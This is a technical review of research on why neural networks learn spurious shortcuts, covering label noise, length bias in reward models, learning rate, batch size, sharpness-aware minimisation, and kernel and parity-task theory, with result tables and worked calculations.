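In the two-stage theory, mislabelled examples have a higher loss than correctly labelled ones at the end of the first stage, so a common remedy for label noise is to discard high-loss examples. Many remedies for shortcuts instead give high-loss examples extra weight, because these are often the ones that contradict the shortcut. When a dataset has both problems, discarding high-loss examples may remove those that contradict the shortcut, while giving them extra weight may amplify the effect of wrong labels.

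In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how badly label noise affects existing methods. They compared GroupDRO, AFR and KNN-RAD with their own method, POTER. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples, while KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours. POTER gives more weight to training images that resemble rare-group images with the same label in a clean validation set, without using the loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

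| Method | Waterbirds, no added flips | 10% | 30% | CelebA, no added flips | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The performance of GroupDRO and AFR, which both depend on the loss, fell almost to the level of guessing. The comparison with noise did not include standard training, so we can't tell from it whether noise makes an ordinary network rely more on the shortcut.

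Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the rare groups. This is much worse than flipping labels at random, because every flip falls in the conflict set. In Waterbirds, these exceptions to the shortcut make up 5% of the training images. If 60% of them have the wrong label, the background matches 98% of the given labels and the bird only 97%, so the shortcut predicts the labels better than the bird does. At the 60% rate, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 88.1% when 10% of the exceptions had the wrong label. POTER still reached 78.3% at the 60% rate, thanks to its clean validation set.

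### Noisy preferences and reward models

Evidence from language models is scarce. The most useful experiment, in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train these models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Length is a well-known shortcut, because reward models often give higher scores to longer answers that are no more helpful.

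Wu trained reward models of two sizes on 160,800 pairs and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of them. The test pairs stayed the same, so the swaps were the only intended difference between conditions.

| Swapped training pairs | Correlation between length and score | Fall in accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | – |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 points |
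| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 points |

As noise increased up to 30%, the scores followed length more closely, while accuracy fell only a little. Random swaps weaken every feature's link with the label by the same factor, so length did not become a better predictor relative to the other features. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, since training lasted only one epoch. Perhaps the noise slowed learning, so training ended while length still mattered more than content.

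At 50% noise, the labels contain no information about which answer is better. The ordinary correlation between length and score fell to 0.15, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.39. Wu concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders answers by length. The labels can't have taught it this, which suggests that the tendency came from the pretrained model or from chance.

These correlations do not measure shortcut bias, because longer answers may sometimes be better and Wu did not test the models on pairs in which the shorter answer was clearly better.

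*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of simulated robots, did examine how a system behaves when it acts on the learned reward. It found that rewards with high test accuracy could still produce bad behaviour. For example, a feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Noise in the preferences was one of several factors that could make such errors worse.

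Random labels can also reduce reliance on a shortcut if they are applied to the right examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on "ties", pairs of answers with the same core features and a randomly chosen winner. The longer answer in a tie wins only half the time, so ties are evidence that length doesn't matter. The method selects ties by their influence on the model's reliance on shortcuts.

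The table sorts the results by the type of noise and when it enters training.

| Noise | When it applies | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips, fixed | Throughout, until memorised | Favours the shortcut in Qiao and Low's theory; can reverse the relation between ordinary and OOD accuracy (Sanyal and colleagues) |
| Random label flips, fixed | Until early stopping | Less memorisation; the relation stays positive (Sanyal and colleagues) |
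| Label flips only in the rare groups | Throughout | Favours the shortcut, which predicts the labels better than the core feature above a 50% flip rate |
| Label flips redrawn at every step | Throughout | Less memorisation, better use of a weak signal; shortcut reliance not measured (Huang and colleagues) |
| Random label flips, fixed | Pretraining only | Mixed: less reliance on the easy feature in slab data, more in some image data (Vashisht and colleagues) |
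| Random swaps of preferences | Throughout one epoch | Scores follow length more closely, up to 30% swaps (Wu) |
| Random winners in tied pairs | Throughout | Less reliance on the shortcut (*Selective Tie Learning*) |
| Noise in the fine detail of images | Throughout | Larger advantage for label-noise training; shortcut reliance not measured (Huang and colleagues) |
| Gaussian noise in images | Throughout | Higher shortcut bias on Coloured MNIST (Li, Gai and Zhang) |

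## 2023–2026: experiments with batch size and learning rate

A higher learning rate and a smaller batch both increase gradient noise. In recent experiments, both changes greatly reduced networks' reliance on shortcuts. But these settings also change other aspects of training, and some of the benefit appears even without random sampling.

### Large learning rates

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. In its datasets, the core feature always indicates the label and the shortcut usually does. Its version of Coloured MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, which match in 97.5% of the training images. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side, one that determines the label and a brighter one that matches it 97.5% of the time. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph with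 a digit that matches the photograph's class 90% of the time.

Most runs used batches of 100 and a constant learning rate, and ended when the network had fit every training label. Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate until training diverged or accuracy collapsed. In the test images, the shortcut was unrelated to the label, so about nine in ten of them belonged to the conflict set. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over the learning rates tried. (For CelebA it is worst-group accuracy, with gender as the core feature and hair colour as the shortcut.)

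| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin transformer | 10⁻⁷–10⁻⁴ | 40.9% | 48.2% |

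Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. Assuming the ResNet-18 correctly classified all the Coloured MNIST images outside the conflict set, its accuracy on the conflict set rose from 65% to 91%. Under that assumption, its shortcut bias was at most 0.35 at the lowest accuracy and 0.09 at the highest. These are upper bounds because, with ten classes, a wrong answer need not be the one that matches the colour. The learning rate made little difference to the small fully connected network. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

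Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of a ResNet-18 one at a time, including momentum, focal loss and ASAM. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Focal loss gives extra weight to examples the network finds hard. ASAM is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which is explained below.

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
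| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 85.0–95.9% | 25.9–40.4% |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |

The paper lists a range of 0.01 to 0.3333, apparently the inverse of the batch size, so the batch sizes seem to have ranged from 100 down to 3. Changing the batch size had nearly as large an effect as changing the learning rate, as we would expect if the ratio η/B mattered. But the penalty on squared weights had a similarly large effect, even though it adds no sampling noise. Combining this penalty with a high learning rate gave the best results, up to 94.3% on Coloured MNIST.

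The networks trained with large learning rates also had sparser activations, consistent with the theory that gradient noise selects sparse solutions. However, accuracy began to improve at learning rates too low to increase this sparsity, so sparsity probably did not cause the improvement.

### The effect of confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues explain that networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate. At that stage, the networks misclassify the conflict examples and classify the rest correctly. A large learning rate makes a network's outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in both its right and wrong answers.

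If all outputs grow by a factor k, the cross-entropy loss on a wrongly classified example grows roughly in proportion to k, while the loss on a correctly classified one shrinks like exp(−αk), where α is the original margin in favour of the correct class. The ratio of the first loss to the second therefore grows like k·exp(αk).

For example, suppose there are two classes, every example has a margin of 1, and the conflict set contains 2.5% of the data. At k = 1, the conflict examples account for 10% of the total loss and about 7% of the total pull on the outputs. At k = 5, they account for 95% of the loss and 79% of the pull. Raising k thus gives the conflict examples more weight without anyone having identified them.

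In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflict examples during training. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. There must also be other ways to get the same benefit, because the penalty on squared weights helped about as much even though it tends to restrain the outputs.

The explanation also requires some conflict examples in the training data, and even they may not be enough. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with a noisy linear feature, networks apparently memorised the exceptions, even with learning rates of up to 0.3.

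The argument does not depend on random sampling, because outputs can also grow quickly in full-batch training, and the conflict examples would then dominate the full gradient in the same way.

### Oscillation and the weaker feature

In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a different explanation, which works even with a single training example. In their data, every input contains a weak feature, comparable to the shape of an object. Most inputs also contain a strong feature, comparable to the background. The strong feature has a larger signal, so the network learns it faster.

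The idea is easiest to see with one neuron and one example that has a label of 1 and contains both features. Let s and w be the neuron's responses to the strong and weak features, both positive, and let the output be f = s² + w². With squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies

- s by 1 + c(1 − f),
- w by 1 + αc(1 − f),

where c is twice the learning rate times the squared size of the strong feature. The number α is the squared size of the weak feature divided by that of the strong one, so it is less than 1.

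With a small learning rate, s grows until f is close to 1. Both factors are then also close to 1, so w stops growing while it is still tiny, which is a form of gradient starvation.

If c is somewhat above 1, the steps overshoot. The output can then alternate between 1 − x, below the label, and 1 + y, above it. For s to return to the same value every two steps, its two factors must cancel:

(1 + cx)(1 − cy) = 1, and therefore x − y = cxy.

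The output thus falls further below the label than it rises above it, and the errors don't average to zero. Over the same two steps, w is multiplied by

(1 + αcx)(1 − αcy) = 1 + α(1 − α)c²xy,

which is greater than 1. The weak feature keeps growing for as long as the strong one oscillates. With c = 1.2 and α = 0.04, the output alternates between about 0.53 and 1.30, and w grows by 0.8% every two steps, or about tenfold in 600 steps.

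Lu and colleagues prove a more general version for oscillations that need not repeat exactly. If the output always stays at least δ away from the label, then over T steps

sum of (1 − f) ≥ 2εT − C, with ε = δ(1 − √(1.05 − δ))/4,

where C does not depend on T. The left side drives the growth of w, so w grows exponentially until the network has learned the weak feature. The theorem assumes the oscillation rather than deriving it, however, and it allows only learning rates that correspond to c between 0.5 and 0.8. In the one-neuron model, the output settles at the label in that range, so the theorem's conditions may be hard to satisfy together.

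The simulation used a learning rate outside this range, equivalent to c = 1.2. The training set had 16 examples, two of them without the strong feature, and the test set had 32, including four without it. With a learning rate of 1.2, average test accuracy over five runs was 99.38%, which amounts to one error in total. With a learning rate of 0.1, it was 93.75%, which is what a network would score by guessing on the four examples without the strong feature and getting the others right.

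The strong feature in this model is sometimes missing but never misleading, so there is no conflict set, and a network that has learned both features might still follow the strong one when they disagree. The result is even more limited as an account of gradient noise, because the benefit comes from the size of the steps. The single-example case has no gradient noise, and the larger simulation went through the examples in a fixed order.

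### Perturbing the weights on purpose

At each update, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) deliberately disturbs the weights by taking a small step uphill in the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) compared SAM with ordinary SGD in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*. They measured how well each network represented a feature by training a linear classifier on its last layer, using data in which the two features were unrelated. The table shows the classifier's error.

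| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |

To find out why, Springer and colleagues built a small dataset with a linear feature and a harder spiral-shaped one, and applied the uphill step only to the last layer. The step reduced the weight on the easy feature relative to the hard one. If, for example, it changes the easy feature's contribution to the correct output from 4 to 2 and the hard one's from 0.5 to 0.6, the network becomes less confident, and the example's influence on the weights becomes about six times as strong. Each feature's gradient also scales with its last-layer weight, so the hard feature's gradient becomes about 7.5 times as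 large and the easy feature's only about three times. Simulating either effect alone improved the hard feature, and simulating both reproduced the full benefit.

SAM therefore counteracts gradient starvation without extra sampling noise, although both methods still used mini-batches. But a network that represents both features better doesn't necessarily rely less on the shortcut. SAM also improved the representation of the usual shortcuts, which are the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. Barsbey and colleagues' results with ASAM are more direct evidence about reliance. ASAM's highest accuracy was close to the best from large learning rates on Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST, but 13 points lower on MNIST-CIFAR.

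### What else changes with batch size

A smaller batch means more updates per pass through the data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed how much this can matter in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and gradually adapted the settings to full-batch training.

| Training | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
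| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and more stable steps closed 18 points of the 20-point gap. A penalty on large gradients over small blocks of images closed the rest, and it approximates a known side effect of mini-batch training. These results show that other methods can replace gradient noise, but they don't show that the noise has no effect. Crude substitutes for the noise didn't work. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient reduced accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors instead raised it only to 79.25%.

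Geiping and colleagues measured only ordinary test accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts. Li and colleagues later compared full-batch training with batches of 128 on Coloured MNIST and found that colour remained more prominent with the full batch.

A large learning rate prevents the weights from settling in sharply curved minima, even without gradient noise. Near a minimum with curvature H, each full-batch step at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηH, so the weights can settle there only if H is below 2/η. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 2,000 to 20.

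The stopping time matters because networks usually learn the shortcut first. On Barsbey and colleagues' Coloured MNIST, a network that has learned only colour fits 97.5% of the training labels. If two runs make the same number of passes over the data, the large-batch run makes fewer updates and may stop while the network still relies mainly on colour. Barsbey and colleagues reduced this problem by training until the networks fit every label. Training further, until the loss fell below 10⁻⁵, made little difference. But their stopping rule doesn't equalise the number of updates, and a network can fit every label by memorising the examples that colour misclassifies.

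Very small batches also complicate experiments with ResNets, which rescale their activations using the average and spread within the current batch. These statistics are very noisy when a batch has only three images. To keep such effects out of their comparison, Geiping and colleagues computed the statistics over small, fixed blocks of images even in full-batch training.

Small batches could instead increase reliance on shortcuts. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) argues that a small batch is more likely to contain chance correlations, which a model may then learn. It added irrelevant private content to the images used to fine-tune a vision-language model, and measured how similar the gradients were with and without that content. On one dataset, the similarity was 78.4% with a batch size of 1 and 84.6% with a batch size of 8, which shows that irrelevant content disturbs individual steps more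 when batches are small. These disturbances may cancel out over many steps, so the result is weak evidence of greater reliance on shortcuts.

Using mini-batches alone is not enough to avoid a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD preferentially learns the shortcut in one artificial problem. Its additional simulations used batches of 5,000 and learning rates of 0.01 and 0.05, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) was at most 10⁻⁵. They therefore don't test whether much noisier training would help.

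### How to isolate gradient noise

A cleaner experiment would vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate and the number of updates the same. For example, copies of one network could start from the same weights and make 20,000 updates on Coloured MNIST with clean labels, using batches of 32, 128, 512 and the whole training set. The small-batch runs would make fewer passes through the data, but each image would have the same total influence on average, because it would appear in fewer batches and count for more in each.

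The learning rate should be low enough for full-batch training to be stable, and the network should not use batch statistics. Researchers would measure accuracy on the conflict set and the other images throughout training. If smaller batches gave a lower shortcut bias after the same number of updates, gradient noise would be the likely reason. If batch size made no difference, the earlier benefits probably came from extra updates or unstable steps. Repeating the experiment at a higher learning rate would show whether noise has any additional effect once full-batch training also oscillates.

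Barsbey and colleagues' batch-size runs come close to this design. They apparently kept the learning rate fixed, and most of their test images were in the conflict set, but they did not match the number of updates across runs.

It is also possible to vary the noise without changing the batch size. At each step, the experimenter would compute both the full gradient ∇L and a mini-batch gradient g, and update the weights with

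∇L + m(g − ∇L).

Setting m to 0 gives full-batch training, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary SGD. Values in between multiply the variance of the noise by m² and keep its mean at zero. Every update requires a full pass through the data, which is practical on a dataset as small as MNIST.

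## 2024–2026: why the shortcut is learned first and where it sits in the network

In most of the experiments so far, networks learned the shortcut before the core feature. Gradient starvation explains how this hinders learning of the core feature, but it assumes that one feature is stronger or more common. Since 2024, researchers have tried to explain why the shortcut is learned first and to find which parts of a network carry each feature.

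### The neural tangent kernel

When a network takes a gradient step on one image, its outputs on other images change too. If ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output on image x with respect to the weights, a small step on x changes the output on another image x′ in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much the network learns about one image from another. For N training images, its values form an N × N matrix, and each eigenvector of that matrix is a pattern of outputs across the training set. One pattern might be +1 on every red image and −1 on every green one.

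In the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move, the kernel stays almost constant. With squared loss, the network then learns each pattern independently. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt), so if colour has an eigenvalue of 10 and shape an eigenvalue of 1, the network learns colour ten times as fast.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out which features get the large eigenvalues in a linear network. They assume that the data form clusters, with large clusters for the examples where the shortcut matches the label and small ones for the exceptions. Let πₖ be the share of the data in cluster k, m the distance of its centre from the origin, and v the average variance within clusters in any one direction. If the centres are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

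v + πₖm².

Large clusters therefore have large eigenvalues, and the network learns them first. But a head start need not last. After training, the weight on the direction of cluster k is

πₖm / (v + πₖm²).

If the clusters have no internal variation (v = 0), this is 1/m for every cluster, whatever its size. With variation, the large clusters get more weight. The table compares a cluster containing 45% of the data with one containing 5%, for m = 1.

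| Variance within clusters | Weight for the large cluster | Weight for the small cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

A weight on any direction also passes the variation in that direction on to the output. The error this adds is the same for every cluster, but fitting a small cluster reduces the total error less. Adding noise to the inputs increases v, so input noise can favour the shortcut even if the network memorises nothing. The formula for the final weights describes the best linear predictor, so it doesn't depend on the lazy regime. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect in a small ReLU network with four clusters of points, where the decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the points were widely scattered.

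They also proved that spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that had helped on Coloured MNIST, can't remove this bias. As the penalty gets very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one squared loss produces, which still depends on the cluster sizes.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA matched the top eigenvectors of the kernel better than the true labels did. But the researchers had chosen these shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, so the better match is unsurprising. A test on MNIST digits with a patch in the corner is more convincing. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, it matched the top eigenvectors more closely.

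### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated each 100-dimensional input by embedding two numbers, one for each feature. Multiplying one number by a constant made that feature more available without changing its predictivity.

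The core feature was 90% predictive. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks preferred it. With a large enough advantage in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 matches the best possible classifier. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times the scale of the core feature, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations were more biased than linear networks.

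A theorem about the kernels of wide two-layer networks agrees with the last result. It finds no availability bias in linear networks. In ReLU networks, the bias favours the feature with the larger value of

scale × μ,

where μ is the distance from the average of either class to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations. A 90% predictive feature has μ = 1.28 and an 85% predictive one has μ = 1.04, so the weaker predictor wins if its scale is more than 1.24 times as large. The theorem is better at giving the direction of the bias than its size. It measures how the network's output responds to rescaling each feature, and the two responses differ only from the ninth derivative onwards. It also uses a simplified version of the ReLU kernel.

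This need not contradict Lim and colleagues' finding that linear networks can favour a shortcut, because Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes that examples vary little within each class. In that limit, the effect of cluster size disappears too. The papers also study different advantages: Hermann and colleagues vary the scale of a feature, while Lim and colleagues vary the number of examples that support it.

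Availability also matters in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each shape indicate the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if the square was more predictive. On a version of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive, networks used the background far more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed. These changes affected availability but not predictivity, so the improvements are good evidence that availability causes some of the reliance on the background.

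### How noise can hide the weaker feature

Li and colleagues measured how much of the variance in pixel values across Coloured MNIST images each feature explains. Colour explained 25.43% and digit class 16.61%.

The real difference is much larger than these figures suggest, because the two shares overlap. Since colour matches the digit class in 90% of the images, the average images of the two digit classes differ in colour as well as shape. They contain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the full colour difference, which by itself would produce 0.8² × 25.43% = 16.3% of the variance. If the classes are equally large, separating the two effects leaves only about 0.6% for shape and 25.1% for colour. Colour thus explains roughly 40 times as much variance as shape. (A network can combine pixels into better shape features than a class average, but it has to learn these first.)

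To link variance to the speed of learning, Li and colleagues prove that the top eigenvectors of an approximate two-layer ReLU kernel lie close to the main directions of variation in the data. The guarantee is weak for real images. If any two training images are nearly identical, it is informative only when the gap between two neighbouring eigenvalues is almost half the sum of all of them. In a more persuasive direct check, they found that the two main directions of variation largely reflected colour, both in the raw images and in an untrained network's gradients.

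They then use a known result about random matrices to ask what noise does to a feature. Suppose that the matrix of similarities between N images is

βvvᵀ + W,

where v is a pattern of unit length that assigns each image its value of the feature, β is the feature's strength, and W is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise whose entries have variance σ²/N. The eigenvalues of the noise alone fill the range from −2σ to 2σ. As N grows, there are two cases:

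- If β is at most σ, the feature's eigenvalue disappears among those of the noise, and the corresponding eigenvector has nothing to do with v.
- If β is greater than σ, the eigenvalue stands out at β + σ²/β. The squared overlap between its eigenvector and v is 1 − σ²/β².

A squared overlap of 1 means the noise has not changed the feature's direction. The table shows the overlap for a shortcut of strength 3 and a core feature of strength 1.2.

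| Noise σ | Shortcut (β = 3) | Core feature (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

Raising the noise from 1 to 1.5 weakens the shortcut only slightly but eliminates the core feature. This fits the finding that Gaussian noise in the images increased shortcut bias on Coloured MNIST.

The threshold supports only limited conclusions, for three reasons. First, the theorem adds noise directly to the similarities, whereas noise in the pixels would affect them in a more complicated way. Second, the theorem describes what one can recover from the inputs alone, but a network also has labels, so losing the eigenvector suggests that the network will learn the core feature slowly, not that it can't learn it. Third, the noise hides whichever feature is weaker. If the shortcut were a faint mark in one corner of the image, noise could hide it first and so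 reduce the network's reliance on it.

### Slower learning of the core feature

Kernel theory is most reliable at the start of training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies what happens afterwards, using inputs made of +1s and −1s. In its parity tasks, each feature is the product of several entries, and products of more entries are harder to learn. In a typical run, the core feature was a product of ten entries, the shortcut was a product of four, and the two agreed on 90% of the examples. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and saw new examples at every step, so it could not benefit from memorising them.

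Simpler and more reliable shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. Reliability made little difference up to a certain level, after which the delay grew sharply. Even when the shortcut and the core feature agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When examples were limited, slower learning led to worse final results.

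The size of the delay follows from a short calculation. Let κ be the share of the training data in the conflict set, and suppose that part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible. It then gives a probability of 1 − κ to the label that the shortcut indicates. With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the weights with a strength of one minus the probability of its correct label:

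- κ for an example where the features agree, and these are a share 1 − κ of the data;
- 1 − κ for an example in the conflict set, which is a share κ of the data.

The average pull towards the core feature is therefore 2κ(1 − κ). Without a shortcut it would be ½, so the shortcut multiplies it by

4κ(1 − κ).

With a conflict set of 10%, this is 0.36, and the core feature starts to grow about 2.8 times more slowly. With a conflict set of 1%, it is 0.04, and the core feature starts to grow 25 times more slowly. The pull on the core feature doesn't fall to zero, as it would under complete gradient starvation, because the shortcut still gives wrong predictions on the conflict set.

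Qiu and colleagues could still read the shortcut from the last hidden layer late in training, after the network had learned the core feature, unless the shortcut had been unreliable from the start (agreeing with the label about 60% of the time). Their formula for the loss shows why. If the output is the sum of one contribution from each feature, and the conflict set is 10% of the data, the best size for the shortcut's contribution is log 9, or about 2.2, before the network learns the core feature. As the core feature's contribution grows, this falls only to about 1.1. The core feature's contribution can then exceed the shortcut's on every example, so a network may have a shortcut bias of zero and still represent the shortcut internally.

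This also helps explain why *last-layer retraining* works. The method keeps the earlier layers of a trained network and fits a new last layer on data in which the shortcut is uninformative. Qiu and colleagues found that it mainly reduces the weights on neurons that carry the shortcut. The benefit was largest early in training, when the network had started to learn the core feature but still gave most of the weight to the shortcut.

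Networks don't always learn the shortcut first, in a separate stage. In *staircase* tasks, a feature depends on a sum of products of increasing length, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, so learning the short products helps with the long ones. The networks learned parts of both features at the same time. This is a problem for methods that stop a first network early and treat its mistakes as the conflict set. On the staircase data, the overlap between the real and predicted conflict sets was never more than half of their union, and retraining with extra weight on the predicted set didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

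### A proof for the XOR problem

Qiu and colleagues could analyse only separate stages of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a two-layer ReLU network from random starting weights to the point where the shortcut dominates.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, which is the XOR problem. Neither number alone predicts the label, since each matches it exactly half the time. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label on all examples outside the conflict set, so a single weight is enough to use it. The remaining numbers are random.

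In the first phase, each neuron's shortcut weight comes to have the same sign as its output weight. If the signs differ, the shortcut moves predictions in the wrong direction, so the gradient soon reverses the shortcut weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR signal can also grow exponentially, but its initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d.

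The second phase lasts for most of training. The network is now confident about the examples outside the conflict set, so they produce smaller gradients and the shortcut grows more slowly. The same confidence suppresses the XOR signal, and the suppression increases exponentially as the network's outputs grow.

The theorem concerns a training time long enough for a similar network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% outside the conflict set and 0% inside it, so the shortcut bias tends to 1.

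The theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. As d grows, the share of examples in the conflict set must shrink to zero faster than 1/log d. All labels are correct. The batch size must be much larger than d·log⁶(d)/θ², where θ is the size of the starting weights. For d = 100, the numerator alone is about 950,000, and dividing by θ² makes the requirement far larger. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large d, but it clearly describes training with very little gradient noise. It shows that a network can favour a shortcut even without data noise.

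If the conflict set is a fixed share κ of the data, the shortcut can't keep growing, because the conflict examples push back harder as the network gets more confident. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified model of this case with a single neuron. The shortcut's contribution to the output settles at

γ* = log((1 − κ)/κ),

where the network's confidence equals the shortcut's reliability. The signal meanwhile grows exponentially at the rate

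R = 2κ(1 − κ)γ*,

which contains the same factor 2κ(1 − κ) as the average pull in the parity tasks. If the signal starts at strength s₀, it catches up with the shortcut after a time of about

log(√γ* / s₀) / R,

measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. The table shows the results for s₀ = 0.01.

| Conflict set κ | Time until the signal catches up | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
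|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 253 |
| 20% | 10.7 | 215 |
| 40% | 21.3 | 427 |

With a conflict set of 1%, the network needs almost five times as long as with 10%. A training run that ended after 500 steps would leave one network relying mainly on the shortcut and the other on the signal. (The formula starts when the shortcut has already reached its final strength, so a real run would need some extra time.)

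In the last row, the weakest shortcut unexpectedly delays the signal more than one that is right 80% or 90% of the time. The simplified neuron uses a single output weight for both features, and this weight stays as large as the shortcut weight. A weak shortcut therefore leaves a small output weight, which slows learning of the signal. This result is probably an artefact of the simplified model, since the two features ended up in different neurons when LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated whole networks.

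Those simulations support the broader prediction. With a large enough conflict set, several neurons began to learn the XOR signal around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although a weaker form of the shortcut remained.

### Are there separate subnetworks?

Li and colleagues base their theory of mini-batch training on a stronger claim about where the features sit. They assume that every neuron belongs to either a core or a shortcut subnetwork, and that connections between the two have little effect in the long run. Each subnetwork also has some connections that fit noise, because colour alone can't distinguish two images that have the same colour but different labels.

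To test the assumption, they trained a network on Coloured MNIST, froze all but the last layer, and refitted that layer twice, once to predict digit class and once to predict colour. A penalty on the total size of the weights favoured solutions that used few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit task used three (numbers 1, 10 and 27) and the colour task used one (number 14).

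The lack of overlap is suggestive, but the penalty could have produced much of it. If ten neurons all responded to colour, the penalty would tend to select the most useful one and leave out the rest. The three digit neurons might also respond to colour without being the best neurons for reading it. Switching off neuron 14 would be a more direct test. If it alone carries the shortcut, the shortcut bias should fall to almost zero while the network still recognises the digits.

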